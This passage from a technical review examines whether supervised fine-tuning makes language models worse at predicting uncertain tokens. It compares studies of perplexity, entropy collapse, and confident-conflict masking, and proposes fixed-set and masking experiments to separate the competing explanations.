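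Aphale and Liu (2026) provide evidence closer to the `grep` example. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, they report that too much SFT leaves almost all the probability on one continuation. In their experiments, further SFT raised the share of problems that a model solved on a single attempt, but lowered the share it could solve within ten attempts once it had later been trained with reinforcement learning.

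Wang, Bi and colleagues measured the narrowing token by token. A base model wrote solutions to 300 mathematics problems, and the base and fine-tuned models then scored those same solutions. The researchers counted an alternative to the written token as plausible if it was among the base model's ten most likely tokens and had a probability of at least 0.05. Standard SFT on general instructions pushed between 3.7% and 13.3% of these alternatives below 0.001, depending on the model, while the great majority stayed above that level. The result covers only tokens other than the target, so it can't show whether the targets lost probability.

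### Arbitrary choices in the recorded text

Overconfidence of this kind matters little if the choice is arbitrary. An agent that nearly always starts with `grep` may solve as many problems as one that varies its commands, even though it predicts the recorded trajectories less well. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) gives the example of "essentially", "basically" and "roughly" in ordinary prose. A model that assigns most of the probability to one of these words would get a low score when the text uses another, although the meaning hardly changes.

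Wang, Fu and colleagues added the top-ten condition to deal with stylistic mismatches. It filters out tokens to which the model gives a very low probability, such as an unusual variable name, but keeps `find` where the model predicted `grep`, because both are among the ten most likely tokens. Removing comments and agents' thoughts from the scored text doesn't filter out this arbitrary choice either, because it is part of a working command.

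Generating the test trajectories the same way as the SFT data reduces the mismatch but can't eliminate it. If the method produces all four commands equally often, a model can learn that distribution perfectly and still be unable to predict which command comes next. Three passes over the same examples might then teach it to favour one command more strongly than the data justify. That would make its predictions on a fixed set worse, but wouldn't by itself mean that its reasoning was impaired.

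### Measurements that would settle the matter

The easiest control is to score both models on the same tokens, chosen where the base model is uncertain. This requires no further training, only saving the list of those positions and looking up the fine-tuned model's probabilities there. Studies should also report how many tokens enter and leave the set when it is selected again using the fine-tuned model.

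Wang, Fu and colleagues discuss a precedent, LongPPL, from *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024). It measures perplexity only on tokens that depend on distant parts of a long text. LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on a test of long-context ability, while ordinary perplexity had none. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses a version in which a single reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, picks the tokens used to score every other model. It also discards texts with fewer than ten selected tokens, because their scores sometimes spiked. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) specifies the exact saved version of the model that picked its tokens, and fixes the selection before comparing training methods.

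Choosing tokens by the base model's uncertainty gives the fine-tuned model an advantage. The base model was least certain at these positions, and another model of equal quality will tend to be more certain there, much as students picked for one bad exam result tend to do better on the next exam. A drop on these tokens would therefore be strong evidence of harm, but a modest improvement would be weaker evidence against it. Applying the top-ten condition to the base model's predictions has the opposite effect, because it keeps only positions where those predictions were reasonably good. Choosing positions with a third model, by entropy alone, would avoid both problems.

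HE-SNR doesn't transfer well to a fixed set, so log-loss is the safer measure there. HE-SNR divides by entropy, which works when every entropy is above 1.24, but on a fixed set some will be close to zero after SFT. If the fine-tuned model gives 0.99 to a wrong token and 0.01 to the target, the ratio is about 0.18, which is better than the 0.133 that A, B and C averaged before SFT.

Reporting top-1 and top-10 accuracy beside the log-loss, again on the fixed set, would distinguish several kinds of change:

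| Change after SFT | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Log-loss falls | Re-selection produced the reported drop |
| Log-loss rises, both accuracies hold | The model ranks tokens about as well but is overconfident |
| Log-loss rises, top-1 accuracy falls, top-10 accuracy holds | The model now prefers other candidates, which may be just as good |
| Log-loss rises, both accuracies fall | The model more often misses the recorded continuation altogether |

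The test text should also come from several sources that neither model has trained on. *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention* (2026), for example, computes perplexity relative to a baseline model on each of three collections of text, then averages the results. For coding agents, the sources could include trajectories from unrelated agents and the patches that human developers wrote for the same issues. A drop confined to other agents' trajectories would suggest that SFT had taught the model one agent's style. Text sampled from the base model would be a poor choice, because a model is the best possible predictor of its own samples, so any change to it would look like harm.

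None of this fully solves the `grep` problem, because a solution requires more than one valid continuation for each context. Standard SFT treats the recorded token as the only right answer. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) identifies this assumption and relaxes it for training. Researchers could also relax it for evaluation. At each uncertain position, they could force the agent to continue with each plausible token in turn, let it finish the task and run the hidden tests. They could then add up the probability that each model gives to the tokens that lead to working patches.

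If all four commands lead to working patches, that total is 1 both before and after SFT, so the rise in perplexity from 4 to 6.15 does no harm by this measure. If `grep` leads to a dead end and the other three work, the total falls from 0.75 to 0.3, and SFT has made the agent worse at its job. Measuring the total takes a lot of compute, because a hundred positions with ten candidates each would require a thousand agent runs, and more if the outcomes vary from run to run.

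## Do other studies find the same thing?

A direct check of Wang, Fu and colleagues' result would score a base model and the same model after SFT alone on text that neither has trained on, and would look separately at a fixed set of uncertain tokens. Eight other studies cover parts of this, but none does all of it, so none is a replication. They measure how tuning affects perplexity on different kinds of text, which predictions it changes, how much it narrows a model's choices, and how the loss changes on hard tokens in the training data.

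### Perplexity on familiar and unfamiliar text

The fall in global perplexity is the less surprising half of the result, because the LongCat models' test trajectories closely resembled their training examples. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) saw average loss fall in a similar setting. In *The Imitation Game*, they rewrote competitive programming problems as reasoning exercises in everyday language, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of these and mathematics problems. They held back 1% of the examples, and the loss on those fell from 0.44 to 0.39 during training, equivalent to a fall in perplexity from 1.55 to 1.48. Some of the held-back exercises may have been very similar to ones in the training data, since the researchers generated about 20 versions of each programming problem.

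Tuned models can do worse on text from other sources. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions that had gone through RLHF. They used nine collections of text: Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, news stories and additional papers published after the models' release, one set of instructions with answers, and three sets of chat conversations. The tuned models had consistently higher perplexity, even on the chat conversations, which are the kind of text that RLHF prepares a model for.

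To check whether the change was only superficial, the researchers then trained both versions of each model further on text from the same collections. The tuned versions still did worse. Some extra training wasn't enough to restore the lost ability, but this doesn't prove the ability was gone for good.

Overconfidence alone could also raise perplexity, even if the right tokens stayed near the top of the model's ranking. To test this, Li, Shi and colleagues had Llama 2 predict the last word of passages from Lambada and counted how many wrong guesses ranked above the right one. The ranking was also worse after RLHF, with the average count rising from 7.6 to 10.0 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

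The larger model still got the word exactly right almost as often as before (66.5% of the time, compared with 67.6%), so most of its extra wrong guesses probably came from passages the base model also missed. This resembles the pattern in the LongCat models, whose predictions stayed about as good on easy tokens but got worse on hard ones. But nobody sorted these passages by uncertainty, and a few passages where the right word ranks very low can change an average like this a lot.

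The tuned models in this study had been through preference training, so it can't show the effect of SFT alone. The finding that SFT lowers global perplexity comes from text that closely matches the SFT data, and this study is mainly a warning that perplexity could rise on other text, such as a news story or even someone else's chat logs.

### Which predictions change

Perplexity gives one number for a whole text, so it doesn't show where tuning makes a difference. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared tuned and base models token by token. A tuned model first answered 1,000 questions, always choosing its most likely token. For each token in an answer, the researchers then gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

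The token chosen by the chat version of Llama-2-7b ranked first in the base model 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The lower-ranked tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried the facts of an answer.

Two of the three pairs of models in a further breakdown isolate SFT: Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. In all three pairs, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. The differences also shrank as an answer went on, probably because the earlier text had already set the tone. Results from short chat answers may therefore overstate how much SFT changes a coding agent's predictions. The LongCat models' test trajectories averaged about 25,000 tokens, so most of the scored actions came after a long stretch of the agent's own work.

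Zhang and colleagues used the same method in 2026 to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. Their starting models had already had instruction tuning, so the figures describe a second round of training:

| Where the trained model's token ranked in the starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78.9% | 95.1% |
| Second or third | 15.6% | 4.8% |
| Lower | 5.5% | 0.2% |

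*Sparse but Critical* also found that SFT changes predictions at far more positions than reinforcement learning does. Part of the gap may be due to the amount of training rather than the method. SFT ran for about 1,500 steps and reinforcement learning for 190, and SFT's learning rate (which scales the size of each update) was five times as high.

Changing more predictions didn't make these models worse overall. After SFT, average scores for general reasoning, mathematics and coding rose in all three models that Zhang and colleagues trained. Scores on some individual tests fell. For example, Qwen3-8B dropped from 40.5 to 34.2 on MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs. Reinforcement learning raised most of the averages further.

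Neither of these token-by-token studies could have detected poor predictions by the tuned model, because the tuned model wrote the text. The target at every position is the tuned model's own most likely token, so only the other model can be wrong. Wang, Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring existing trajectories.

### Disagreement where the base model is uncertain

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) compared Llama-2-70b-chat with its base model on answers the chat model had written to school mathematics problems. The two models usually had the same most likely token at positions where the base model's top probability was very high. Disagreement grew as that probability fell, and below 0.1 they disagreed more than 90% of the time.

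Positions like that are very uncertain. If no token has a probability above 0.1, the probability must be spread over at least ten tokens, so the entropy is at least ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The larger changes were also concentrated where the base model was uncertain. Its top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where the chat model chose a token outside the base model's top three.

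But a tuned model can disagree with its base model without being worse at prediction. When ten tokens are about equally likely, a tiny change in the probabilities can put a different one first. Two models choosing at random among the same ten tokens would disagree 90% of the time. We would therefore expect a disagreement rate roughly that high at the most uncertain positions even if tuning had neither taught the model anything there nor damaged it. Where the change is meaningful, it can be an improvement.

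The main experiment in *NUDGING* suggests that it often is. Fei and colleagues let a base model write until the probability of its top choice fell below a threshold, had a small tuned model supply the next word, and then let the base model continue. Across eleven tests, Llama-2-70b averaged 33.8 by itself and 57.9 with help from the 7-billion-parameter chat model, slightly more than the 56.7 of Llama-2-70b-chat. The small chat model averaged 42.5 by itself.

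Much of that gain probably came from getting the base model to answer in a useful way at all. In one example, the base model immediately gives a wrong answer, but works through the problem correctly once the small model has inserted "So, let's". Inserting words like these could help a base model even if it made the model worse at predicting some recorded text.

Results for OLMo-7b give more direct evidence about where tuning does damage. The base model scored 18.8 on the school mathematics problems and its tuned version scored 14.1, a small alignment tax. When the base model wrote the answers but a tuned model chose the words wherever the base model was uncertain, the score rose to 24.2. If tuned choices at uncertain positions had caused the drop, we would expect them to lower the base model's score too.

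I would be too quick to rule out damage at uncertain tokens on this basis.

The inserted words came from a different tuned model with only a billion parameters. Fei and colleagues reported the uncertainty threshold that gave the best results. The study also doesn't isolate SFT, because Llama-2-chat went through RLHF too.

### How far SFT narrows a model's choices

Measuring entropy after each stage of training can separate the effect of SFT from the effects of later stages. In a study mainly about tuned models that keep repeating one answer, Liu measured top-10 entropy, as in *HE-SNR*, in three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the same model after SFT, and Zephyr, which adds preference training. Each version answered 200 questions.

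| Stage | Mean top-10 entropy (nats) | Even split with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.175 | 3.2 tokens |
| After SFT | 1.055 | 2.9 tokens |
| After preference training | 0.776 | 2.2 tokens |

SFT accounted for about 30% of the total fall and preference training for the rest. If other models follow the same pattern, comparing a base model with a finished chat model will overstate how much SFT narrows a model's choices.

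However, each version scored its own answers, so the text changed along with the model. Without an independent target token, the figures also can't show whether predictions became more or less accurate.

How certain a model is depends heavily on who wrote the text it reads. When Li, Shi and colleagues ran RLHF models on text the models had generated themselves, the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models on their own text. On existing text from the study's datasets, the RLHF models gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did. If uncertain tokens are selected again after tuning, there may therefore be fewer of them on one text and more on another.

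Wang, Bi and colleagues removed this difficulty in *LP-SFT* by running base and instruction-tuned models over the same existing text. They wanted to count positions where a model divides its probability evenly among k tokens. To tell these apart from lopsided distributions with the same entropy, they calculated two effective numbers of candidates from the thirty likeliest tokens:

N₁ = exp(H) and N₂ = 1 / Σ q²

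where H is the entropy and q is a rescaled probability. For an even split over k tokens, both numbers equal k. For a lopsided distribution N₂ is smaller, because squaring gives more weight to the largest probabilities. Take a model that gives one token 0.8 and twenty others 0.01 each. N₁ is 3.0, the same as for an even three-way split, but N₂ is only 1.6. The researchers counted a position as an even k-way split if N₁ was within 0.3 of k and N₂ was more than 95% of N₁.

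Instruction tuning increased even splits mainly when they were over one to five tokens. For splits over more than five, the increase weakened or became a decrease. Of the splits over one to five tokens, only four-way and five-way splits have entropies above 1.24 nats, so only they could belong to the High-Entropy Decision Set. Tuning therefore seems to change the mix of tokens above the threshold as well as move tokens across it, which is another reason to compare models on a fixed set.

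These counts don't measure whether the target gained or lost probability at any position. They also come from comparing base models with finished instruction-tuned ones, so they don't isolate the effect of SFT. The study isn't independent of the original claim, since it shares its first author and one other with *HE-SNR*.

### Loss on hard tokens in the training text

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from Diao and colleagues. During fine-tuning they tracked the loss separately for tokens with an entropy of at least 2.0 nats and for tokens with an entropy of at most 0.5. Standard SFT quickly lowered the loss on the high-entropy group. A threshold of 2.0 nats corresponds to an even split over about seven tokens, so these were more uncertain than many of the tokens in the High-Entropy Decision Set, and the model got better at predicting them. (The low-entropy group matters for the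 theory that forgetting begins with confident conflicts.)

In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found large improvements on surprising tokens. They fine-tuned models on long worked solutions to about 500,000 mathematics problems, with one set of solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and another from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They then examined words on which Qwen3-8B often had a high loss, such as "Perhaps", "Another", "Thus" and "Wait".

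| Source of the solutions | Loss before SFT | Loss after SFT | Typical target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.54 | 1.53 | from 3% to 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.08 | 1.78 | from 2% to 17% |

The researchers chose these words for high loss, not high entropy, so the result concerns surprising tokens, which aren't necessarily uncertain ones. The two groups probably have some overlap, since "wait" was also among the words with the highest average entropy in Wang, Yu and colleagues' study of Qwen3-8B. Several of the researchers work on Meituan's LongCat team, so this is another result from the company behind the models in *HE-SNR*, but it suggests the opposite.

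The same study supports Wang, Fu and colleagues on a different point, that average loss can be a poor guide to ability. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions reached a lower training loss than models trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions (0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6), but did worse on mathematics tests. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% when trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 62.7% when trained on gpt-oss-120b's. Li, Xi and colleagues traced the lower loss to a larger share of very easy tokens in DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On the key reasoning words, the two sets of solutions had fairly similar losses.

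Both results on hard tokens come from text the models were training on, where improvement is close to guaranteed. At each position, cross-entropy training pushes up the target token's raw score with a strength of 1 − p(target), so the push is 0.05 for a target with a probability of 0.95 and 0.75 for one with a probability of 0.25. Uncertain positions therefore get some of the strongest pushes, and after several passes over the text a model can memorise which token came next.

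Memorising helps only on the training examples. In the earlier example, an agent chooses evenly among `grep`, `find`, `ls` and `cat`. Suppose SFT gives a probability of 0.7 to whichever command came next in the most similar training example. The loss on that training example falls from 1.39 to 0.36. In a new trajectory, the memorised command is usually wrong, so the expected loss rises to 1.82.

The two findings are therefore compatible. SFT could improve predictions of uncertain tokens in the training data, as Diao and colleagues found, and still worsen them in new trajectories, as Wang, Fu and colleagues reported. But if the training examples show that `find` works better in large projects, the model can learn that rule instead of memorising the examples, and predict new trajectories better too. Whether SFT improves or worsens predictions in new trajectories will depend on the data and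 the number of passes over it.

### The missing test on a fixed set

Setting the studies side by side shows which combination nobody among them tried:

| Study | Isolates SFT? | Text scored | Separates uncertain tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Shi and colleagues, perplexity | No | Existing text from nine collections | No |
| Lin and colleagues | In two of three pairs | The tuned model's answers | No |
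| Fei and colleagues | No | The tuned model's answers | Yes, by the base model's top probability |
| Zhang and colleagues, token shifts | Yes, but from instruction-tuned models | The trained model's answers | No |
| Liu | Yes | Each model's own answers | No |
| Wang, Bi and colleagues, even splits | No | Existing datasets | Yes, but without scoring targets |
| Diao and colleagues | Yes, but from instruction-tuned models | Training data | Yes |
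| Li, Xi and colleagues | Yes | Training data | No, selects by loss |

Wang, Bi and colleagues came closest to a fixed-set test when they counted the plausible alternatives that standard SFT had nearly eliminated. Their count isolates SFT and avoids re-selection, because the base model alone determined which alternatives to track. But it leaves out the targets and uses text the base model wrote.

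Either of two existing experiments would supply the missing measurement with small changes. Diao and colleagues would need to plot loss on held-out examples and follow the same high-entropy tokens throughout. *LP-SFT* would need to make its comparison on text from another source, using the targets at positions where the base model is uncertain.

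## Does the harm begin at uncertain tokens or at confident ones?

If SFT does make a model worse at predicting uncertain tokens, the damage could begin at those tokens or elsewhere in the training text. One explanation is that the training text shows only one continuation where several would be valid, so training takes probability away from good alternatives. Another is that the damage begins at confident conflicts, where the model gives a high probability to one token but the training text contains a different one. Training on these conflicts could disrupt what the model had already learned, and the disruption could spread to its other predictions. The first explanation suggests training less strongly on uncertain tokens, while the second suggests doing so on confident ones.

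### What one training step does

A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which measures how the loss changes as each score changes, is

p − 1 for the target token

p for every other token

where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. Training moves each score against its gradient. The target's score goes up, and every rival's score goes down in proportion to the rival's own probability.

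In the earlier example, `grep`, `find`, `ls` and `cat` each have a probability of 0.25. If the training text has `grep`, the gradient is −0.75 for `grep` and 0.25 for each of the others. One step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, raises the probability of `grep` to 0.475 and lowers the others to 0.175 each. As the other commands become less likely, their gradients shrink. At this illustrative step size, it would take about 250 repetitions to bring each of them below 0.001.

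The same weights produce the scores in every context, so an SFT step that favours `grep` in one place also shifts scores in many others. If every position had its own scores, SFT would affect only the positions in its training text, so any damage to predictions on new text has to come through the shared weights.

### One continuation where several are valid

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) argue in *SED-SFT* that cross-entropy quickly pushes a model toward the one path in its training text, until it concentrates on a few ways of responding. If an agent types `grep` in a training example, that is evidence that `grep` works there, but not that `find` doesn't. Cross-entropy still lowers the probability of `find`, exactly as much as it would for a mistake that started with the same probability. The base model may have learned from an enormous amount of text that both commands are reasonable, and fine-tuning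 on a few thousand examples could override that.

SFT may also push hardest on the least important words. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro sort the tokens of reference answers into core tokens, which carry the reasoning, and trivial ones, which a writer could easily replace. Qwen3-4B gave most core tokens a high probability, while most low-probability tokens were trivial. Since the push on a target is 1 − p, SFT pushes hardest on low-probability tokens. Some of these tokens do matter, though. As the researchers left more of them out of training, scores fell slightly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, probably because they include rare technical terms.

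However, showing one continuation at a time isn't enough to cause harm. Suppose the same context comes up many times in the training text, and each of the four commands follows it a quarter of the time. For a model that gives `grep` 0.25, the average gradient on its score is

¼ × (0.25 − 1) + ¾ × 0.25 = 0

If the model's probabilities already match how often each continuation occurs, the updates from different examples cancel on average and the model doesn't change. The average gradient on a token's logit is the token's probability minus its actual share of the continuations, so with enough examples, cross-entropy training moves the model toward the true distribution. Pretraining also shows one continuation at a time, and it taught the model to split probability evenly between equally common continuations.

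Harm requires another problem with the data or the training. The data may contain so few similar contexts that one command is overrepresented by chance. Repeated passes may teach the model to expect the same command after the same context. Or the examples may come from a narrow source, such as an agent that nearly always types `grep`, so the model learns that habit correctly but predicts other agents badly. For the LongCat models, the three passes are a more likely cause than a narrow source, because the test trajectories matched the training data.

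Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, measured how repeating training data affects predictions on held-out text. They continued a model's pretraining on a mixture that included 100 million tokens of mathematical text, repeated up to 180 times. They grouped the held-out tokens by the base model's confidence, so changes in which tokens the model found uncertain during training couldn't affect the result. On the half where the base model was most confident, loss quickly fell almost to zero and stayed there. On the quarter where it was least confident, loss fell at first and later rose markedly. Accuracy on mathematics problems peaked after about 50 passes and then dropped sharply.

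This comes close to the fixed-set test that nobody has run for SFT, and it shows that heavy repetition can damage predictions at hard tokens while leaving those at easy tokens intact. But predictions at the hard tokens improved before they got worse, so we can't tell from this result whether three passes over agent trajectories are too many. The researchers also call the hard group high-entropy but say they sorted tokens by the base model's likelihoods, so the group may consist of tokens the base model assigned low probability rather than tokens where it was uncertain.

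Another way to test the explanation is to train on several valid answers to each question. Liu, Wu and colleagues compared three reference answers with one. The extra answers helped slightly on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but the score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 34.1% to 33.5%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions about things like format and length, both versions did worse than the untuned model. The researchers blame conflicting gradients. The result is weaker evidence against the single-continuation explanation than it looks, because three answers to a question usually diverge within a few words, after which each position again has only one continuation.

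### How many alternatives vanish

Wang, Bi and colleagues also counted how many plausible alternatives nearly vanish under two replacements for standard SFT. They call the share that falls from at least 5% to below 0.1% the collapse rate:

| Training method | Collapse rate |
|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 3.7–13.3% |
| DFT | about 70% |
| LP-SFT | 0.8–1.8% |

LP-SFT adds a loss term that preserves the base model's relative probabilities of the alternative tokens. *On the Generalization of SFT* proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives the target.

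DFT's high rate makes sense given its objective. Its weighting means that training maximises the target's average probability, whereas cross-entropy training maximises its average log probability. If `grep` is the next command 40% of the time and the other three are each next 20% of the time, cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches those shares, but DFT's objective is best when the model gives `grep` all the probability. DFT therefore favours narrowing a model's choices even with unlimited data.

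The collapse rate doesn't show where in the training text the damage began. The models had trained on general instructions, not on the mathematics solutions used for the count, so the alternatives vanished because training on other text changed the shared weights. Updates at uncertain tokens, at confident conflicts or at both could have caused that. The vanished alternatives were also not necessarily all good, because a token with a probability of 5% may be a mistake that SFT should remove.

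Chen and colleagues found a similar ordering in whole answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with different losses and measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in wording among a model's outputs, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. A higher score means less variety. Standard SFT scored 43.1 and DFT 51.3, while their own method, which restrains the target's probability only where the model has several plausible options, scored 35.6. The choice of loss therefore affected variety, but they give no score for the model before training, so the results don't show how much variety standard SFT removed.

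### Training against a confident prediction

Diao and colleagues compared SFT data with text the model had generated itself, which is what reinforcement learning trains on. In the model's own text, most tokens had either high probability or high entropy. The SFT data also contained a cluster of tokens with low probability and low entropy, the confident conflicts. Many of these tokens were names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms or noise. Since reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than SFT, they suspected that the confident conflicts were responsible for the difference.

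They argue that a model has to change a lot to give up a prediction it is sure of, and that the change can overwrite general knowledge. The gradient partly supports this. Its overall size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

| Position | Push on the target's score | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right: target 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Even four-way split: target 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
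| Even ten-way split: target 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Confident conflict: target 0.01, a rival 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.39 |

The gradient is about 1.6 times as large at the confident conflict as at the four-way split. Raising the target's probability to 0.9 also requires a larger increase in its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), at the conflict. The increase is 6.8 from a starting probability of 0.01, compared with 3.3 from 0.25.

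Most of this difference comes from the target's low probability, though, rather than the model's confidence in another token. If a model splits its probability evenly over a hundred tokens, the target also has a probability of 0.01, and the gradient's size is almost 1. For any very unlikely target, the size is between about 1 and 1.41, however confident the model is. The AdamW optimiser that Diao and colleagues used also rescales its updates, so a larger gradient doesn't translate directly into a larger change in the weights.

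A confident conflict concentrates the downward push on one token. In the confident conflict, that token's score gets a push of 0.97, whereas with a hundred equal candidates each rival's score gets a push of only 0.01. The model may have had good reason to predict that token. If the token expresses a fact, the training step makes the model less likely to state the fact, and the change can spread to other contexts through the shared weights.

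Some evidence suggests that knowledge is easier to damage at confident tokens. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a training term that rewards a model for spreading its probability more widely. Limiting the term to the 20% most uncertain tokens gave significantly better scores on knowledge-heavy tests. The paper's explanation is that confident tokens are often facts, such as nouns and numbers, which the model needs to keep stable. However, the experiment made the model less certain rather than training it to be certain of something else.

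### What happens when training skips some tokens

Diao and colleagues tested their theory in a pilot experiment. They masked tokens in the bottom 15% for both entropy and target probability, so these tokens stayed in the text but didn't count towards the loss. Forgetting almost disappeared on their benchmarks, and they concluded that confident conflicts are its main cause.

The pilot is good evidence that training on confident conflicts contributes to forgetting in this setup, which used instruction-tuned models and ten passes over the data. It doesn't show that uncertain tokens are harmless, because the paper reports no run that masks uncertain tokens instead. Masking confident conflicts also removes some of the largest gradients, so the model probably changes less overall. That alone could reduce forgetting, whichever tokens the gradients came from.

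Skipping confident tokens can also stop a model from learning. In a later experiment, Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability. This prevented forgetting, but Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score fell from 68.3 to 65.6, even though it was training on mathematics. Their final method, EAFT, which scales each token's loss by the model's entropy, raised the score to 69.3.

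They take this as a sign that confident conflicts carry information the model needs. But this mask also removed confident tokens that the model already predicted correctly. Those tokens have tiny gradients at first, but training on them may preserve good predictions while other tokens change the weights. When Liu, Wu and colleagues trained models only on low-probability targets, scores fell far below those of standard SFT.

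It is also unclear how many tokens the mask removed. For a variant designed to match it, Diao and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.17 times the maximum entropy over twenty tokens, or about 0.5 nats. About half of the tokens that Wang, Yu and colleagues examined had entropy below 0.01 nats, so this cutoff could remove much more than 15% of a training text.

Diao and colleagues' results for DFT suggest that confident conflicts aren't the whole cause. When the target has a probability of 0.01, DFT multiplies the gradient by 0.01, which nearly removes it. If confident conflicts caused most forgetting, DFT should prevent most of it. But GLM4-9B lost 8.4 points on general tests with DFT and 6.0 with standard SFT, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 4.1 with DFT and 3.2 with SFT. Only Qwen3-4B lost less with DFT (3.0, compared with 4.6).

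*ProFit* contains something closer to the missing control. Liu, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 2,000 general instructions for a single pass, using different subsets of the tokens. Two of the models lost ability after standard SFT on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and on IFEval:

| Tokens used in training | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, IFEval | Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | Qwen3-14B, IFEval |
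|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.5 | 33.0 | 83.4 | 52.6 |
| All (standard SFT) | 55.4 | 31.3 | 78.0 | 36.7 |
| High-entropy tokens only | 46.5 | 30.7 | 78.2 | 38.0 |
| High-probability targets only | 87.6 | 48.9 | 89.6 | 58.0 |

Training only on high-entropy tokens excludes positions where the model confidently predicts a token other than the target, but scores were still about as low as with standard SFT, or lower. Excluding low-probability targets, whether the model was confident or uncertain, prevented the losses. These results suggest that unlikely targets at uncertain positions did much of the damage. Repeated examples can't explain the harm, since training made only one pass over the data, but a small, narrow dataset could.

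The comparison is confounded because the high-entropy run also skipped the confident tokens that the models already predicted well, which may explain its poor results. It also rests on two models from one family. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B improved on both tests after standard SFT, so there was no decline to prevent. OLMo-2-7B did get worse on GPQA-Diamond, from 21.7 to 13.6, and leaving out low-probability targets raised the score only to 14.7.

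*Probability-Entropy Calibration* objects to giving confident tokens less weight in training, because they include the mistakes most worth correcting. In its example, the training text reads "The answer is, umm essentially" followed by a number. Weighting by entropy emphasises the filler "umm", which has high entropy, while a confident wrong answer gets little correction. The researchers also inserted noise into text and found that 55% of it fell among the 10% of tokens emphasised most when weighting by entropy, compared with 40% when weighting by probability. Diao and colleagues accept that their method can protect a model's confident errors along with its knowledge.

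### How damage at confident tokens could show up at uncertain ones

Both explanations could be true, because we can infer little about where errors started from where they appear. Suppose a training step elsewhere happens to raise the score of one wrong token by 1. If the model is evenly split between that token and the target, the target's probability drops from 0.50 to 0.27 and the loss rises by 0.62. If the target starts at 0.99 and the wrong token at 0.01, the target's probability drops only to 0.97 and the loss rises by 0.02.

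Some side effects will lower the wrong token's score instead, which reduces the loss. But averaged over a shift of 1 up and a shift of 1 down, the loss still rises by 0.12 at the even split and by 0.005 at the confident position. A small disturbance spread over all of a model's predictions would therefore do most of its damage at uncertain tokens. Confident conflicts could cause such a disturbance while SFT's improvements on easy tokens kept global perplexity falling. This would match what Wang, Fu and colleagues reported, even if training on uncertain tokens had done no harm.

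Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed training effects spreading in this way in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*. They masked the tokens with the highest entropy and those where the model's predictions had moved furthest from the original model's. Even without the cross-entropy loss at these positions, entropy kept falling and predictions kept drifting from the original model's, so the researchers added terms to the loss to counter both changes. They don't say how large the drift was or which of the remaining tokens caused it, but it shows that masking uncertain tokens isn't enough to protect them.

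A training step at an uncertain token could also weaken the model's confident prediction of a fact, because both predictions depend on the same weights. A lower score on a knowledge test such as MMLU therefore doesn't prove that the damage began at confident tokens.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out where the damage begins, researchers could fine-tune the same base model three times, once on all the tokens, once with the confident conflicts masked, and once with the uncertain tokens masked. No run would mask the confident tokens that the base model already gets right. The base model would label every training token in advance, so that tokens wouldn't change groups as the model learned. Researchers would then score each fine-tuned model on both the confident conflicts and the uncertain tokens in held-out text.

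The runs also need a control for the amount of training. Confident conflicts and uncertain tokens differ in number and in the size of their gradients, so masking one group may change the results only because the model is trained less. A fourth run could mask randomly chosen tokens whose gradient sizes add up to about the same total as the masked group's. If the two groups have very different totals, each would need its own random control.

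If standard SFT does raise the loss on a fixed set of uncertain tokens in the held-out text, the masked runs would help to explain why:

| Result at held-out uncertain tokens | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Only masking uncertain tokens prevents the rise | The damage begins where the text shows one of several valid continuations |
| Only masking confident conflicts prevents the rise | The damage begins at confident tokens and spreads through shared weights |
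| Each mask prevents part of the rise | Both contribute |
| Random masking works equally well | The amount of training matters more than the kind of token |

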